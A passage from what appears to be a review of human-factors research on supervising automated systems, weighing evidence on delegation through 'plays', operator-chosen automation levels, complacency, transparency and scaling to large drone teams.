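Long use of plays may be less dangerous than long use of a fixed system, which can run for months without anyone making a decision. Experience may also teach people what a play assumes. Someone who has watched the play run many times probably realises that the detour depends on a stationary launcher, which a newcomer might not. If so, a short experiment would underestimate the benefit of delegation.

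But calling a play can also become a habit, and an operator whose last 200 launchers were all stationary may not check whether this one can move. A short experiment may miss this effect because its participants are still new to choosing plays.

An experimenter could vary how many plays succeed before one doesn't fit the situation, instead of varying the number of surprises. Some participants would encounter the ill-fitting play after a few successful ones, and others after many. Half of each group would choose their own plays, and the other half would have plays imposed on them. If complacency builds up over successful plays, participants will respond more slowly after many than after a few. If choosing the plays protects against complacency, this slowdown will be smaller for participants who chose their own.

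Such an experiment would need about 500 participants, 125 in each of the four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two slowdowns. Each participant provides only one response to a first surprise.

### Good scores with plays that fit

The best-known evidence for plays comes from experiments on performance. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants played capture the flag, supervising up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the condition, participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

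In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions when the opponent might unpredictably attack or defend. A play that suits a defending opponent may be a poor choice against an attacking one, so participants presumably had to see what the opponent was doing and match the play to it. But the interface may have helped simply because calling a play is faster than steering several robots one at a time, so participants could notice a little later what the opponent was doing and still respond in time.

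In the second experiment, people performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, though their workload rose slightly. Shaw and colleagues later found a similar result. Having both lets people take over manually when no play fits, without having to do everything the slow way the rest of the time. This would help even if it made no difference to what people noticed.

For the third experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues built eight interfaces that differed in how broad a task the operator could delegate and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Operators performed better with the flexible interfaces when they controlled four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight. Reduced awareness or too little time to give commands could explain the loss, but the game's results can't separate the two explanations.

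A later NASA test shows more fully how operators can score well while paying poorer attention. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) recruited six pairs of young men who already knew each other and played video games for at least ten hours a week. None had flown a drone. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones during eight-minute missions. One partner watched a building exit in a city, and the other watched a stretch of suburban road.

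Their most important task was to attack military vehicles on which a gun had appeared, after confirming each one with a second drone's camera. They also had to track unarmed military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. Everyone worked under three arrangements:

- **Manual control**: participants set every flight path and pointed every camera themselves.
- **Sensor tools**: they still flew the drones by hand but had help with the cameras, such as linking two of them to the same spot.
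- **Plays**: they could send drones to watch a place, send them along a road, or have them lock their cameras on a target and prepare the weapons. The participant still had to fire.

The experiment had no condition with fixed high automation, so it compared delegation with manual work and with a different kind of aid.

| Measure | Manual | Sensor tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
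| Civilian vehicles marked | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| Time to answer a chat message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Mission score, as a share of the maximum | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

Plays gave the highest mission score, but the difference from manual control was not statistically significant. The score did not include speed, and plays were faster. In the city, an attack took about 33 seconds with plays and 65 with manual control. Workload ratings did not differ. The analysis treated the twelve participants as separate cases even though partners shared their drones, so these comparisons are probably somewhat less certain than the published statistics suggest.

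The mission consisted largely of three jobs, and there was a play for each: watching a place, watching a road and attacking a target. Fern and colleagues attribute the benefit directly to this close fit. They warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit an environment where tasks change often, and that being able to modify a play then becomes critical.

Participants answered fewer chat messages when using plays than under manual control. Fern and colleagues suggest this may be due to tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one part of the display and neglect the rest. They also suggest that manual control made people look around the screen more widely, or that participants needed more practice with the new aids. The same drop occurred with the sensor tools, so it may have little to do with delegation. People using plays also answered faster when they did answer, which suggests they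 had not stopped looking at the chat window altogether.

Whatever the cause, the difference in chat replies would hardly have affected the mission score. A correct reply earned 10 points and an attack on an armed vehicle 50. A typical mission had three armed vehicles, seven other military targets, 30 civilian vehicles and six messages, for a maximum of 500 points, 60 of them from chat. People answered about 0.6 more messages per mission when working by hand, which was worth at most 9 points. With plays, they marked 8 per cent more of the civilian vehicles, which was worth about 17 points.

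The chat messages were also the closest the experiment came to testing awareness. They contained questions about the mission, such as how many targets the team had tracked or how many drones the participant was currently controlling. Participants sent more replies under manual control but did not give more correct ones. This rough evidence suggests that people using plays knew about as much as people who did everything by hand, but there were so few messages per mission that the test could easily have missed a difference in either direction.

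## Do supervisors who can choose still rely too much on automated aids?

People who set their own level of automation can still become complacent when the automation works well. They also overrule aids that are more accurate than they are. Much of the evidence comes from simulated process plants and simple detection tasks, so it applies to drone operators only by analogy.

### What do people choose?

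Being able to choose the level of automation can prevent over-reliance only if people use that choice. In one experiment, 40 participants ran a complex process-control simulation and could choose among six levels of automation. During a two-and-a-half-hour test, which followed three hours of training, most seldom changed level. Most also chose a level that automated most of the tasks but left the decisions to them, which resembles "approval" in Miller's grades of permission.

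*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) describes much the same habits in pooled data from five experiments with 154 participants. About 95 per cent clearly favoured one level of automation and used it more than half the time. The favourites were mostly intermediate levels, and participants who switched usually made a small adjustment.

A drone operator with these habits would set route planning to the approval level at the start of the mission and leave it there, so the automation would in practice be fixed. The operator's chosen level may still suit them better than one the designer picked, because preferences in the 40-person experiment varied widely. But operators who choose only once per mission get little of the engagement that delegation is supposed to bring.

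Participants who rarely switched automation levels weren't necessarily inattentive. The process-control system was equally reliable throughout the test, so a participant who found a suitable level early had little reason to change it.

### Complacency among people who choose

The process-control system worked correctly either all or half of the time in training, and either all or 60 per cent of the time in the test. Participants who had the fully reliable system in the test showed complacency, even though they could have chosen a lower level of automation. Those who had the unreliable one performed worse and were less self-confident.

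Participants' experience in training made little difference to their performance or complacency. This is surprising because people in the life-support experiments checked an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. But if the 40 participants were evenly divided, only 20 had trained with each kind of system, and a comparison that small could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation.

Everyone in the experiment had adaptable automation, so the experiment shows that choice does not eliminate complacency, but it cannot show whether choice reduces it. A group with a fixed level of automation might have checked the system just as little, or far less. Rarely checking a system that never fails may not count as complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

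A related experiment with 36 participants had comparison groups, but both used adaptive automation. Each participant worked for four hours, partly in noise. No arrangement led to clearly better performance. People who set the level of automation themselves managed the system more actively, but that does not necessarily mean they checked it more.

### Choosing compared with a fixed level

The Air Force experiment on operator choice had no fixed level for comparison. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, made the missing comparison at Idaho National Laboratory, although with a simulated chemical plant instead of vehicles. Sixteen of the laboratory's employees learned to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits, and each then worked under four arrangements:

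- **Manual**: the participant set every valve, pump and heater.
- **Intermediate**: the software warned of trouble and proposed a remedy, which it carried out if the participant confirmed.
- **Adaptable**: the participant could hand over any of four groups of tasks, from the heater tank at the start of the process to the two mixing tanks at the end.
- **Automatic**: the software ran everything unless the participant overrode it.

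Participants spent about ten hours on the study over five sessions. Customers' orders changed from time to time, and twice in each 20-minute scenario a fault developed in a pump or its automation. In some of these faults the pump simply began to deliver less, without any explicit warning. The main measure was how long any part of the process was outside its limits:

| Arrangement | Seconds outside limits in the minute after production resumed with a new order | Seconds outside limits in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
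|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Adaptable automation fell between the intermediate and automatic arrangements on every measure in the table. Compared with manual control, it produced 83 per cent of full automation's improvement in routine work and 56 per cent of its harm after a fault. That may be acceptable where faults are rare and do little damage. But the trade-off described by the lumberjack hypothesis still applies, and people coped with faults better when they had to confirm each remedy.

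Le Blanc and colleagues give averages without significance tests, and they do not report how much of the plant the participants automated. The second omission matters because participants had to automate tasks in order, starting with the heater tank, while the faults always occurred at the mixing tanks. Someone who automated only the earlier stages was already controlling the faulty pump by hand. The advantage of adaptable over fully automatic control may therefore come from manual control of that pump rather than from greater vigilance.

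The slow responses are also imperfect evidence of complacency, because a participant whose pump was on automatic had to override it before correcting the flow.

The questions about awareness could hardly distinguish the control arrangements, because average scores were close to the maximum under all of them. Le Blanc and colleagues froze the simulation three times per scenario and asked, among other things, what had happened in the past three minutes. Out of a possible 6, average scores were 5.81 under manual control, 5.74 under both the intermediate and adaptable arrangements, and 5.73 under automatic control.

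Participants rated the situation as most stable and least complex under adaptable automation, and felt that they had the most attention to spare. Their responses to faults do not justify this sense of ease, and an operator who feels in control may see less reason to check the automation.

In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, 101 students each spent about an hour with a harder version of the plant. Performance and awareness did not differ between the adaptable and intermediate arrangements. The students delegated a similar number of actions under both, so the two arrangements were probably too alike in practice to test the value of choice.

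### Who hands over more?

Averages don't show how much people differ in the level of automation they choose. In the Air Force laboratory's experiment on operator choice, highly extraverted participants chose the highest level for the image task, at which the aid's answer stood unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants chose the medium level, at which the aid's answer needed their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation between extraversion and chosen level "very strong", but their summary doesn't give the coefficient or the number of participants.

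Without those figures, it is hard to judge how reliable the finding is. Another personality experiment in the same programme had only 12 participants. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9. Researchers who test several traits against several tasks will also find some strong correlations by chance.

An extravert who chooses the veto-only level may still check every count before letting it stand, so the choice alone does not show complacency. Yuan and Han (2025), in *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency*, studied 48 people doing several tasks at once. People low in conscientiousness, high in openness or low in agreeableness were more likely to be complacent, but extraversion made no significant difference. *Individual Differences In Response To Automation* (2011) reports that the effects of personality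 usually depended on the task. Extraversion, for example, was associated with more worry and frustration in some conditions and less in others. It would be premature to use a personality test to select drone operators or set their automation.

In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals*, Thropp and colleagues gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and shift attention when necessary. They also asked how much computer help each student would want in an imaginary detection task. Students in the lowest quarter for attentional control wanted 67.5 per cent on average, and those in the highest quarter wanted 61.5 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

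Thirty-six of these students, half from each end of the scale, then did real detection tasks. They had to pick out briefly flashed lines, or short tones, from slightly longer ones, with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. At the highest level of automation they could choose, the aid answered and they had three seconds to veto. Students with poor attentional control spent 44 per cent of their time at that level, compared with 29 per cent for the others.

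That gap is only a trend, because the relation between attentional control and the chosen level of automation was not statistically significant. Thropp and colleagues report a gap of 0.56 standard deviations, but their published averages and spreads give about 0.36. Both groups handed more over to the automation when they had to do the visual and auditory tasks together, which suggests that workload also influenced their choices.

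### Relying too little

The same detection tasks give a good example of people using an aid too little. Because the aid was right on 90 per cent of targets and 90 per cent of non-targets, we can calculate its sensitivity:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56

Anyone at the veto level could match this by doing nothing. In a second experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned 32 other students to fixed levels. The 16 at the veto level averaged 2.27, so their vetoes seem to have made the results worse overall. The other 16 answered first, then saw or heard the aid's answer and could change their own. When the lines were their only task, their sensitivity rose from 0.50 before the aid's answer to 1.20 after it, still far below what they would have scored by copying the aid.

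The students who could choose their level of automation showed the same weakness, reaching only 1.25 with the aid on the visual half of the combined task. Some said they generally trusted their own decisions and found the aid's suggestions reassuring. Lehman also found that people can keep control when handing it over would serve them better.

Thropp and colleagues found that people did better with a fixed level, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because it compares two experiments without a direct statistical test. The choosers' overall averages also include answers they gave before getting the aid's advice, while the fixed groups' averages do not. The results show that people with a free choice can rely too little on a good aid, but they are poor evidence that having the choice made this worse.

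*Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection* reports that people with more video gaming expertise relied less on an unreliable aid while supervising several simulated drones. This shows good judgement only if the same people relied more on a reliable aid, since an operator who ignored every aid would produce the same result.

### Choosing what the aid explains

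Operators can also choose how much an aid explains, as in experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. Each mission had two uncrewed vehicles available, and the better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover each vehicle. Weather and other conditions affected these factors. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 80 per cent of missions.

With low transparency, participants saw how much weight the aid gave to each of the three criteria. With high transparency, they also saw charts of the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had not included rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the chart had no rain symbol. Participants could therefore find its mistakes by comparing the chart with the map.

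Asking for the charts added no waiting time, yet many people did without them. In the first experiment, 12 of 73 students never asked for high transparency and 4 always did. In the second, 21 of 88 never did and 12 always did. Overall, participants chose high transparency on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second.

Participants who could choose the aid's level of transparency were no better at telling good advice from bad. In the first experiment, participants rejected good advice 12 per cent of the time with fixed low transparency, 8 per cent with fixed high transparency and 9 per cent when they could choose. They caught bad advice about equally often in all three conditions. Both high transparency and the choice made participants more willing to agree with the aid.

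However, people who agree with an aid more often, and accept some bad advice as a result, are not necessarily relying on it too much. A rough calculation from the first experiment's averages suggests that participants who could choose accepted about 31 per cent of the bad advice. Given how well they could tell good advice from bad and how often the aid was right, they would have made the fewest mistakes by agreeing even more often. They would then have accepted about 43 per cent of the bad advice and rejected about 5 per cent of the good advice, and their share of correct decisions would have risen by roughly one percentage point.

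The journal's note for practitioners on Tatasciore and colleagues states that greater transparency improves accuracy, but fixed high transparency produced no significant overall gain in sensitivity in either of the two experiments. The gain appears when the researchers pool six of their experiments, and it comes from people accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice. Because the extra information helped so little in the two experiments, choice had little opportunity to help.

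Choosing what information to see also differs from choosing how much control to give the automation. Participants had to accept or reject the advice on every mission, whatever information they had chosen to see. An operator who lets a drone reroute itself unless overridden may never look at the route. The experiments therefore cannot show whether choosing the level of automation prevents that kind of omission. The two kinds of design can be combined, and *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examines transparency together with handoffs of control.

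Both share the idea that people pay closer attention to something they have chosen. These experiments do not support that idea, but they do not disprove it either, because participants asked for the charts mainly on missions that seemed difficult. The researchers therefore could not fairly compare those missions with the rest.

### What would good choices look like?

Operators choose well if they rely on automation when it deserves it and check it when checking is worth the trouble. In a simple model, a check is worthwhile when

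p × q × L > C

p is the probability that the automation is wrong, q is the chance that a check leads the operator to correct the error, L is the loss if the error goes uncorrected, and C is the loss from checking, including from anything the operator neglects in the meantime.

Suppose checking a drone's route takes one minute and catches four out of five bad routes, while a bad route wastes 50 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if more than 1 route in 40 is bad, because 1/40 × 0.8 × 50 = 1. If a bad route would instead lose a drone that the operator values at 1,000 minutes of work, the threshold falls to 1 in 800. A well-calibrated operator would therefore lower the level of automation, or inspect its proposals more closely, when reliability falls or the stakes rise.

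The evidence that people respond to automation's reliability is encouraging but limited. In *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), 45 participants worked at five levels, from manual to fully automatic, with automation that was 50, 70 or 99 per cent reliable. After each scenario they said which level they would have moved to, and they tended to prefer less automation when it was unreliable. But they never actually switched levels, and the display showed them whenever the automation failed. An operator whose planner has an out-of-date launcher position gets no such sign that the planner has become unreliable.

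People can also adapt without changing the level of automation. Most participants in the 40-person process-control experiment seldom switched levels, yet the experimenters concluded that they could adapt when the automation's reliability changed between training and testing. An operator who has the automation propose routes for approval can keep that setting and study each proposal more carefully after a bad one, and a count of level changes would not include this.

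The effect of higher stakes is less consistent. Tatasciore and colleagues labelled half of the missions in their first experiment high-risk and told participants that mistakes on them would cost more of their bonus. Participants asked for high transparency on 40 per cent of these missions and 37 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in an earlier experiment with a similar task, people facing higher risk checked the aid more and rejected more of its bad advice. Perhaps people facing higher risk examine the information already on the screen more closely but don't ask for more of it.

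Perceived difficulty had a clearer effect on whether participants chose high transparency. They rated the missions on which they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Finding a mission difficult is a sensible reason to want help, but it is a poor guide to whether the aid is wrong. For example, a simple detour can be dangerous if the launcher has moved.

An aid could give a more direct warning by displaying how confident it is. In an experiment on automated advice with such a display, people relied less on the aid when its confidence was low. They rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, and took longer to decide. Overall, the display brought no benefit. For a route planner, showing the age of the launcher report might be more useful, because the operator would then know what to check.

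## Do the results hold for trained crews, other systems and larger vehicle teams?

Most participants in the experiments on choosing and delegating were new to the system, and they seldom supervised more than a handful of vehicles. Professionals have months or years of practice. That experience could make choosing the level of automation more useful, since experts have a better idea of when automation is likely to go wrong, or less important, if experts keep track of events at any level.

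### Army pilots and automation by consent

In a November 2025 report, Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory describe an experiment with 24 Army pilots, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator, none of which involved supervising drones. They put out warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, kept a moving circle on a target, and balanced the fuel in two tanks.

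Software could take over any of these tasks. It estimated workload from a model that covered 192 combinations of tasks. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software selected the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, it selected a task to give back to the pilot. In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the software made the change and the pilot could not refuse.

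Every pilot worked for ten minutes under each of four arrangements, which combined the two kinds of handoff with two displays. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits, while the opaque display showed only the switches.

The voluntary handoff gave pilots less choice than adaptable automation does, because the software proposed which task to hand over and when. In Miller's grades of permission, the experiment compared software that needed the pilot's approval with software that had close to full authority. No condition used fixed automation, so the experiment can show whether consent improves adaptive automation but not whether either arrangement is better than a fixed level.

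Vogl and colleagues measured awareness by freezing the simulator and asking the pilots questions, as in SAGAT. The table gives the average scores, along with the pilots' scores on the radio task and their workload ratings.

| Measure | Forced, opaque | Voluntary, opaque | Forced, transparent | Voluntary, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
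| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Averaged over the two displays, voluntary handoffs raised comprehension by 0.20 and lowered perception by about 0.09. Both differences were significant, but the handoffs hardly affected projection.

Vogl and colleagues also combined these scores with self-ratings and eye movements, and report that the kind of handoff had an effect of η² = .58 on the combined measures. For comprehension alone the figure was .63. Eta squared (η²) is a proportion:

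η² = variation due to the handoff ÷ (variation due to the handoff + unexplained variation)

Every pilot worked with both kinds of handoff, so the calculation leaves out lasting differences in performance between pilots. The only unexplained variation is in how much the effect differed from pilot to pilot. If voluntary handoffs had raised every pilot's score by exactly 0.01, η² would have been 1, even though the gain would be too small to matter. A value of .58 means that the effect was fairly consistent across pilots, not that the handoff accounted for 58 per cent of their awareness.

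### What did the pilots understand better?

One of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automatic at any point in the previous round. The generation effect would predict that a pilot who has just pressed the switch remembers this. Remembering it is mode awareness, which a drone supervisor with mixed settings needs, but it falls well short of understanding what is happening in the fuel tanks.

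The question was also easier for pilots who turned down every suggestion, because the correct answer was then "none". With voluntary handoffs, pilots left tasks to the automation an average of 15 per cent of the time with the opaque display and 9 per cent with the transparent one. The standard deviations were about twice those averages, which suggests that a few pilots used the automation a lot and many hardly used it. Part of the gain in comprehension may therefore have come from pilots having fewer handoffs to remember.

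Consent seems to have another benefit, since radio scores averaged 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones. A pilot who loses or regains the radio halfway through a message could easily miss the frequency. Being able to wait until the message ends would help even if it did nothing for awareness.

Giving consent does not seem to have taken the pilots much effort. They rated their workload about the same with both kinds of handoff, whereas the students in the NASA experiment who pressed a button for help found the work clearly harder than their yoked partners did. Answering a suggestion may be easier than continually judging when to ask for help. The lower perception scores may mean that suggestions still drew some attention away from the instruments.

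### Trust or complacency?

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved the calibration of reliance, meaning the match between how much the pilots relied on the automation and how much they should have. Their main evidence is a measure of the time pilots spent looking at the fuel task while it was automatic, which averaged 13 per cent with voluntary handoffs and 26 per cent with forced ones. This was the only individual measure of trust on which the two kinds of handoff differed significantly.

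The researchers scored less looking as more trust, but it could just as well be complacency. They set the automation to perform the fuel task at about 80 per cent, so it had shortcomings the pilots could notice, but they do not report whether the pilots did. Because they kept the reliability the same throughout, they could not test whether the pilots relied on the automation more when it was more reliable.

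This fits poorly with the argument for delegation, which holds that people who choose what to automate monitor it more closely. If anything, these pilots looked at the automated task less. Even that is uncertain, because a pilot who seldom automated the fuel task had few chances to look at it while it was automated.

### A problem with the transparency result

Vogl and colleagues recommended in their earlier review that automation explain its decisions to pilots. But after the experiment they recommended opaque displays as the default, because the transparent display raised workload (η² = .35 on the combined workload measures).

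The averages Vogl and colleagues report do not support this. Only two individual measures differed significantly, and the pilots did better on both with the transparent display. Their multitasking efficiency averaged 0.80 with the transparent display and 0.63 with the opaque one, and their warning-light scores averaged 67.5 and 65.2. The pilots' ratings of their workload differed by less than half a point. Vogl and colleagues also write that the opaque display improved projection, but the average projection score was 0.63 with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one.

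Reversed scoring in either the table or the analysis could explain this contradiction. Until someone resolves it, this experiment gives designers little reason to hide information. The finding that consent improved comprehension is more reliable, since the text and the averages agree.

### More practice at the chemical plant

The Idaho National Laboratory's chemical plant experiment, which Le Blanc and colleagues reported in July 2015, compared adaptable automation with fixed levels, which the Army's experiment did not do. Adaptable automation outperformed the intermediate level after routine changes but not after faults, and it did not improve awareness. The researchers had predicted an advantage on all three.

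The participants were somewhere between novices and professionals. Four of the 16 had worked as process operators. Everyone had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could continue, and then came back for four days of testing. Le Blanc and colleagues arranged this because they suspected that the students in their first experiment had been too inexperienced to build much awareness under any arrangement.

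With practice, the average time the plant spent outside its limits in the minute after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 seconds on the fourth. This 7-second improvement is larger than the gap of about 5 seconds between adaptable automation and the intermediate level, so a ranking based on a first day's work might not hold for someone with a year's experience. Le Blanc and colleagues do not break the improvement down by arrangement, so practice may have reduced the harm from high automation, or it may have helped equally under every arrangement.

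Individual differences were even larger. The best participant averaged 2 seconds outside limits after a fault, and the worst averaged 35. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 trials, about half of all the shutdowns that followed faults in the experiment. The higher shutdown rates under adaptable and automatic control may therefore largely reflect that person's trouble with the plant. The times outside limits are better evidence, although averages alone cannot show whether most participants followed the same pattern.

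Each participant also faced about 32 faults, and someone who expects a fault within minutes is unlikely to become very complacent. The experiment is therefore a better test of how quickly people regain control than of whether they notice a rare failure. It is still one of the most direct tests of the claim that adaptable automation avoids the trade-offs of a fixed level, and the result went against it.

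### Do professional crews escape the trade-off?

Le Blanc and colleagues recommended repeating such work with real nuclear operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews, though not operator choice. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, where a computerised system did more of the procedure in some conditions than in others. Contrary to the lumberjack hypothesis, the crews' awareness rose as automation increased, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

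Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, had already questioned whether levels of automation are a useful basis for designing complex systems, and if they are not, it matters less who sets the level.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the experiment could not support so strong a conclusion. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised. They conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they welcomed the attempt to supply one. Their objections concern what failed, what the researchers measured and how many crews took part.

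A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed, but the procedure software made no mistake. Wickens and colleagues point out that a more capable aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, as long as the aid is working. For a drone supervisor, the broken valve is like a launcher that moves, whereas a failure of the aid would be a planner that puts the launcher in the wrong place.

The objection is fair but not decisive, because the stuck valve also kept the automated procedure from going on to its next step, so the crew lost the automation's help. Such failures are common in real systems, where software depends on valves and sensors that can break. But the crew has a reason to check a procedure that stops, whereas a planner with an out-of-date position keeps producing routes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about silent errors, which are the ones complacent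 operators miss.

The awareness measure has a similar limitation. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argue that operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, a supervisor can know that drone 3's fuel level matters without knowing how much fuel is left. The ratings were specific to the scenario, so a good score probably required some understanding of events. But by the end the crew had had time to work out what was wrong, so the score doesn't measure how much they understood when the valve stuck.

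Only eight crews took part, so a simple comparison of two conditions had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. This small sample could explain why the researchers found no harm after a failure, but not why measured awareness went up.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. A larger analysis, which added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, also found no significant effect of automation on response times or task performance. This makes a large effect less likely, at least for crews who follow procedures in this kind of control room.

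The crews reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased, which suggested a bigger problem than the performance data did. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Professionals may well sense a danger that a study of eight crews is too small to reveal, but they may also dislike unfamiliar software. As in the chemical plant, operators' sense of control is an uncertain guide to their performance.

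Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance either, because their experiment was not originally designed to test the lumberjack hypothesis. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether more automation gave the crews a benefit that might have come with a drawback.

Wickens and colleagues make the stronger argument about this experiment, which is too indirect a test to show that professionals are immune, though they have not shown that the trade-off is as large for professionals as for students. They mention that aviation accident reports, which concern trained people in real aircraft, often cite lost awareness. But these reports leave out flights on which the crew noticed the problem in time, so we cannot use them to estimate how often high automation leads to trouble.

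The dispute also affects the case for letting operators choose the level of automation. If trained crews lose little awareness under high fixed automation, giving them a choice can restore only a little. Drone supervisors might still benefit more than control-room crews, because they may work alone, with no crewmates to notice what they miss.

### From vehicles to groups of vehicles

A supervisor can look at each of three drones in turn, but checking 30 drones for two seconds each takes a minute. Even with no other tasks, a supervisor of 30 drones will usually miss a bad route that is visible for only 20 seconds.

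Supervisors of large teams will probably have to direct groups of vehicles rather than individual ones. Five groups of six drones, with one summary symbol per group, take only ten seconds to check. But a summary can read "on schedule" while one of the six drones flies towards a missile launcher. Supervisors who don't open every group must take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, so they will miss the problem if the alerting aid fails to detect it.

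Situation awareness also means something different when one person supervises groups of vehicles. A good supervisor may know that group B can still photograph the bridge without knowing where drone 17 is. Experimenters would need to ask about both groups and individual drones, because asking only about drones would underrate this supervisor and asking only about groups would not reveal that drone 17 had gone astray.

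Larger teams also change how supervisors choose automation levels. With four possible settings for each of 30 drones, there are 4³⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Setting the level by group reduces this to 4⁵, or 1,024, which is manageable, but each choice then covers six drones, and a supervisor can make it without reading any drone's fuel gauge. If choosing keeps supervisors aware because it makes them look, choosing by group will make them look at the group rather than at each drone.

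Larger teams might reduce complacency in one respect, because failures will be more common. Suppose each route has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance of at least one bad route is about 3 per cent with three drones and 26 per cent with 30. A supervisor who sees a failure in about a quarter of missions is unlikely to think the planner infallible. But the failure will usually be in a drone that has had no problems before. And if all the routes depend on the same wrong launcher position, they may all fail at once after a long run of good missions.

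In the capture-the-flag experiments, the flexible interfaces helped people who controlled four robots but not those who controlled eight, so the benefits of flexible control may not always grow with the size of the vehicle team.

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* measures more directly whether people keep track of their vehicles. Researchers asked a pilot controlling increasing numbers of drones where the drones were, and timed the pilot's gaze response. A pilot who remembers where a drone is can look straight at it, while one who has to search through n symbols in no particular order will look at (n + 1)/2 of them on average, which is 2 symbols for three drones and 15.5 for 30. If the response becomes much slower as the number of drones grows, the pilot is probably searching instead of remembering.

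An advantage of the method is that it does not stop the mission or hide the display. But it measures knowledge of location, and a pilot can find a drone immediately without knowing what it will do next. The experiment measured the effect of adding drones, not of letting the pilot set their automation, so it does not test the claim for delegation.

Crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which a pilot directs drones from the cockpit of another aircraft, is likely to be a harder case than supervision from a console. The pilot may also have to fly the aircraft, which can't be put off for long. Under Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, the pilot would give the drones less attention as flying became more demanding. A voluntary handoff might help if the pilot used it to hand over work before a difficult manoeuvre, but it would help less if the manoeuvre left no time to consider the suggestion.

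### Can a swarm wait for its operator to choose?

Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, argue that it cannot. They propose an interface for swarms of 30 or more vehicles that would estimate the operator's workload, awareness and trust, and adjust itself accordingly. It would address workload first, because an overloaded operator cannot take in more information, by raising the level of automation, postponing less urgent tasks or grouping similar ones. Once the workload was manageable, it would present more information to improve awareness, and then details of the automation's reliability to help the operator trust it appropriately.

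This is a design proposal, not evidence that operators would notice more or miss fewer errors, but it does show a disagreement with the advocates of delegation. Both sides expect a large team to overwhelm an operator who has to manage every vehicle. Miller would let the operator command many vehicles with one play, whereas Kohn and colleagues would have the interface make the adjustments because they think such an operator is too busy to make them.

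Their scheme would need a reliable estimate of awareness during the mission, which is difficult to obtain even in a laboratory. Postponing tasks could also reduce awareness, because operators learn about the mission by doing those tasks. If the interface waits two minutes before showing a request to check drone 17's route, the operator may not learn of the route until the drone is within range of the launcher.

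The voluntary handoffs in the Army experiment suggest a compromise, in which the software proposes a change in the level of automation and the operator approves it. The pilots had only four tasks, however, and approving suggestions takes little effort only when there are few of them. If each of 30 drones prompted one suggestion every ten minutes, the operator would have to answer three a minute. Grouping the suggestions would reduce the number, but the operator would then approve changes to several drones at once, perhaps without looking at any of them.
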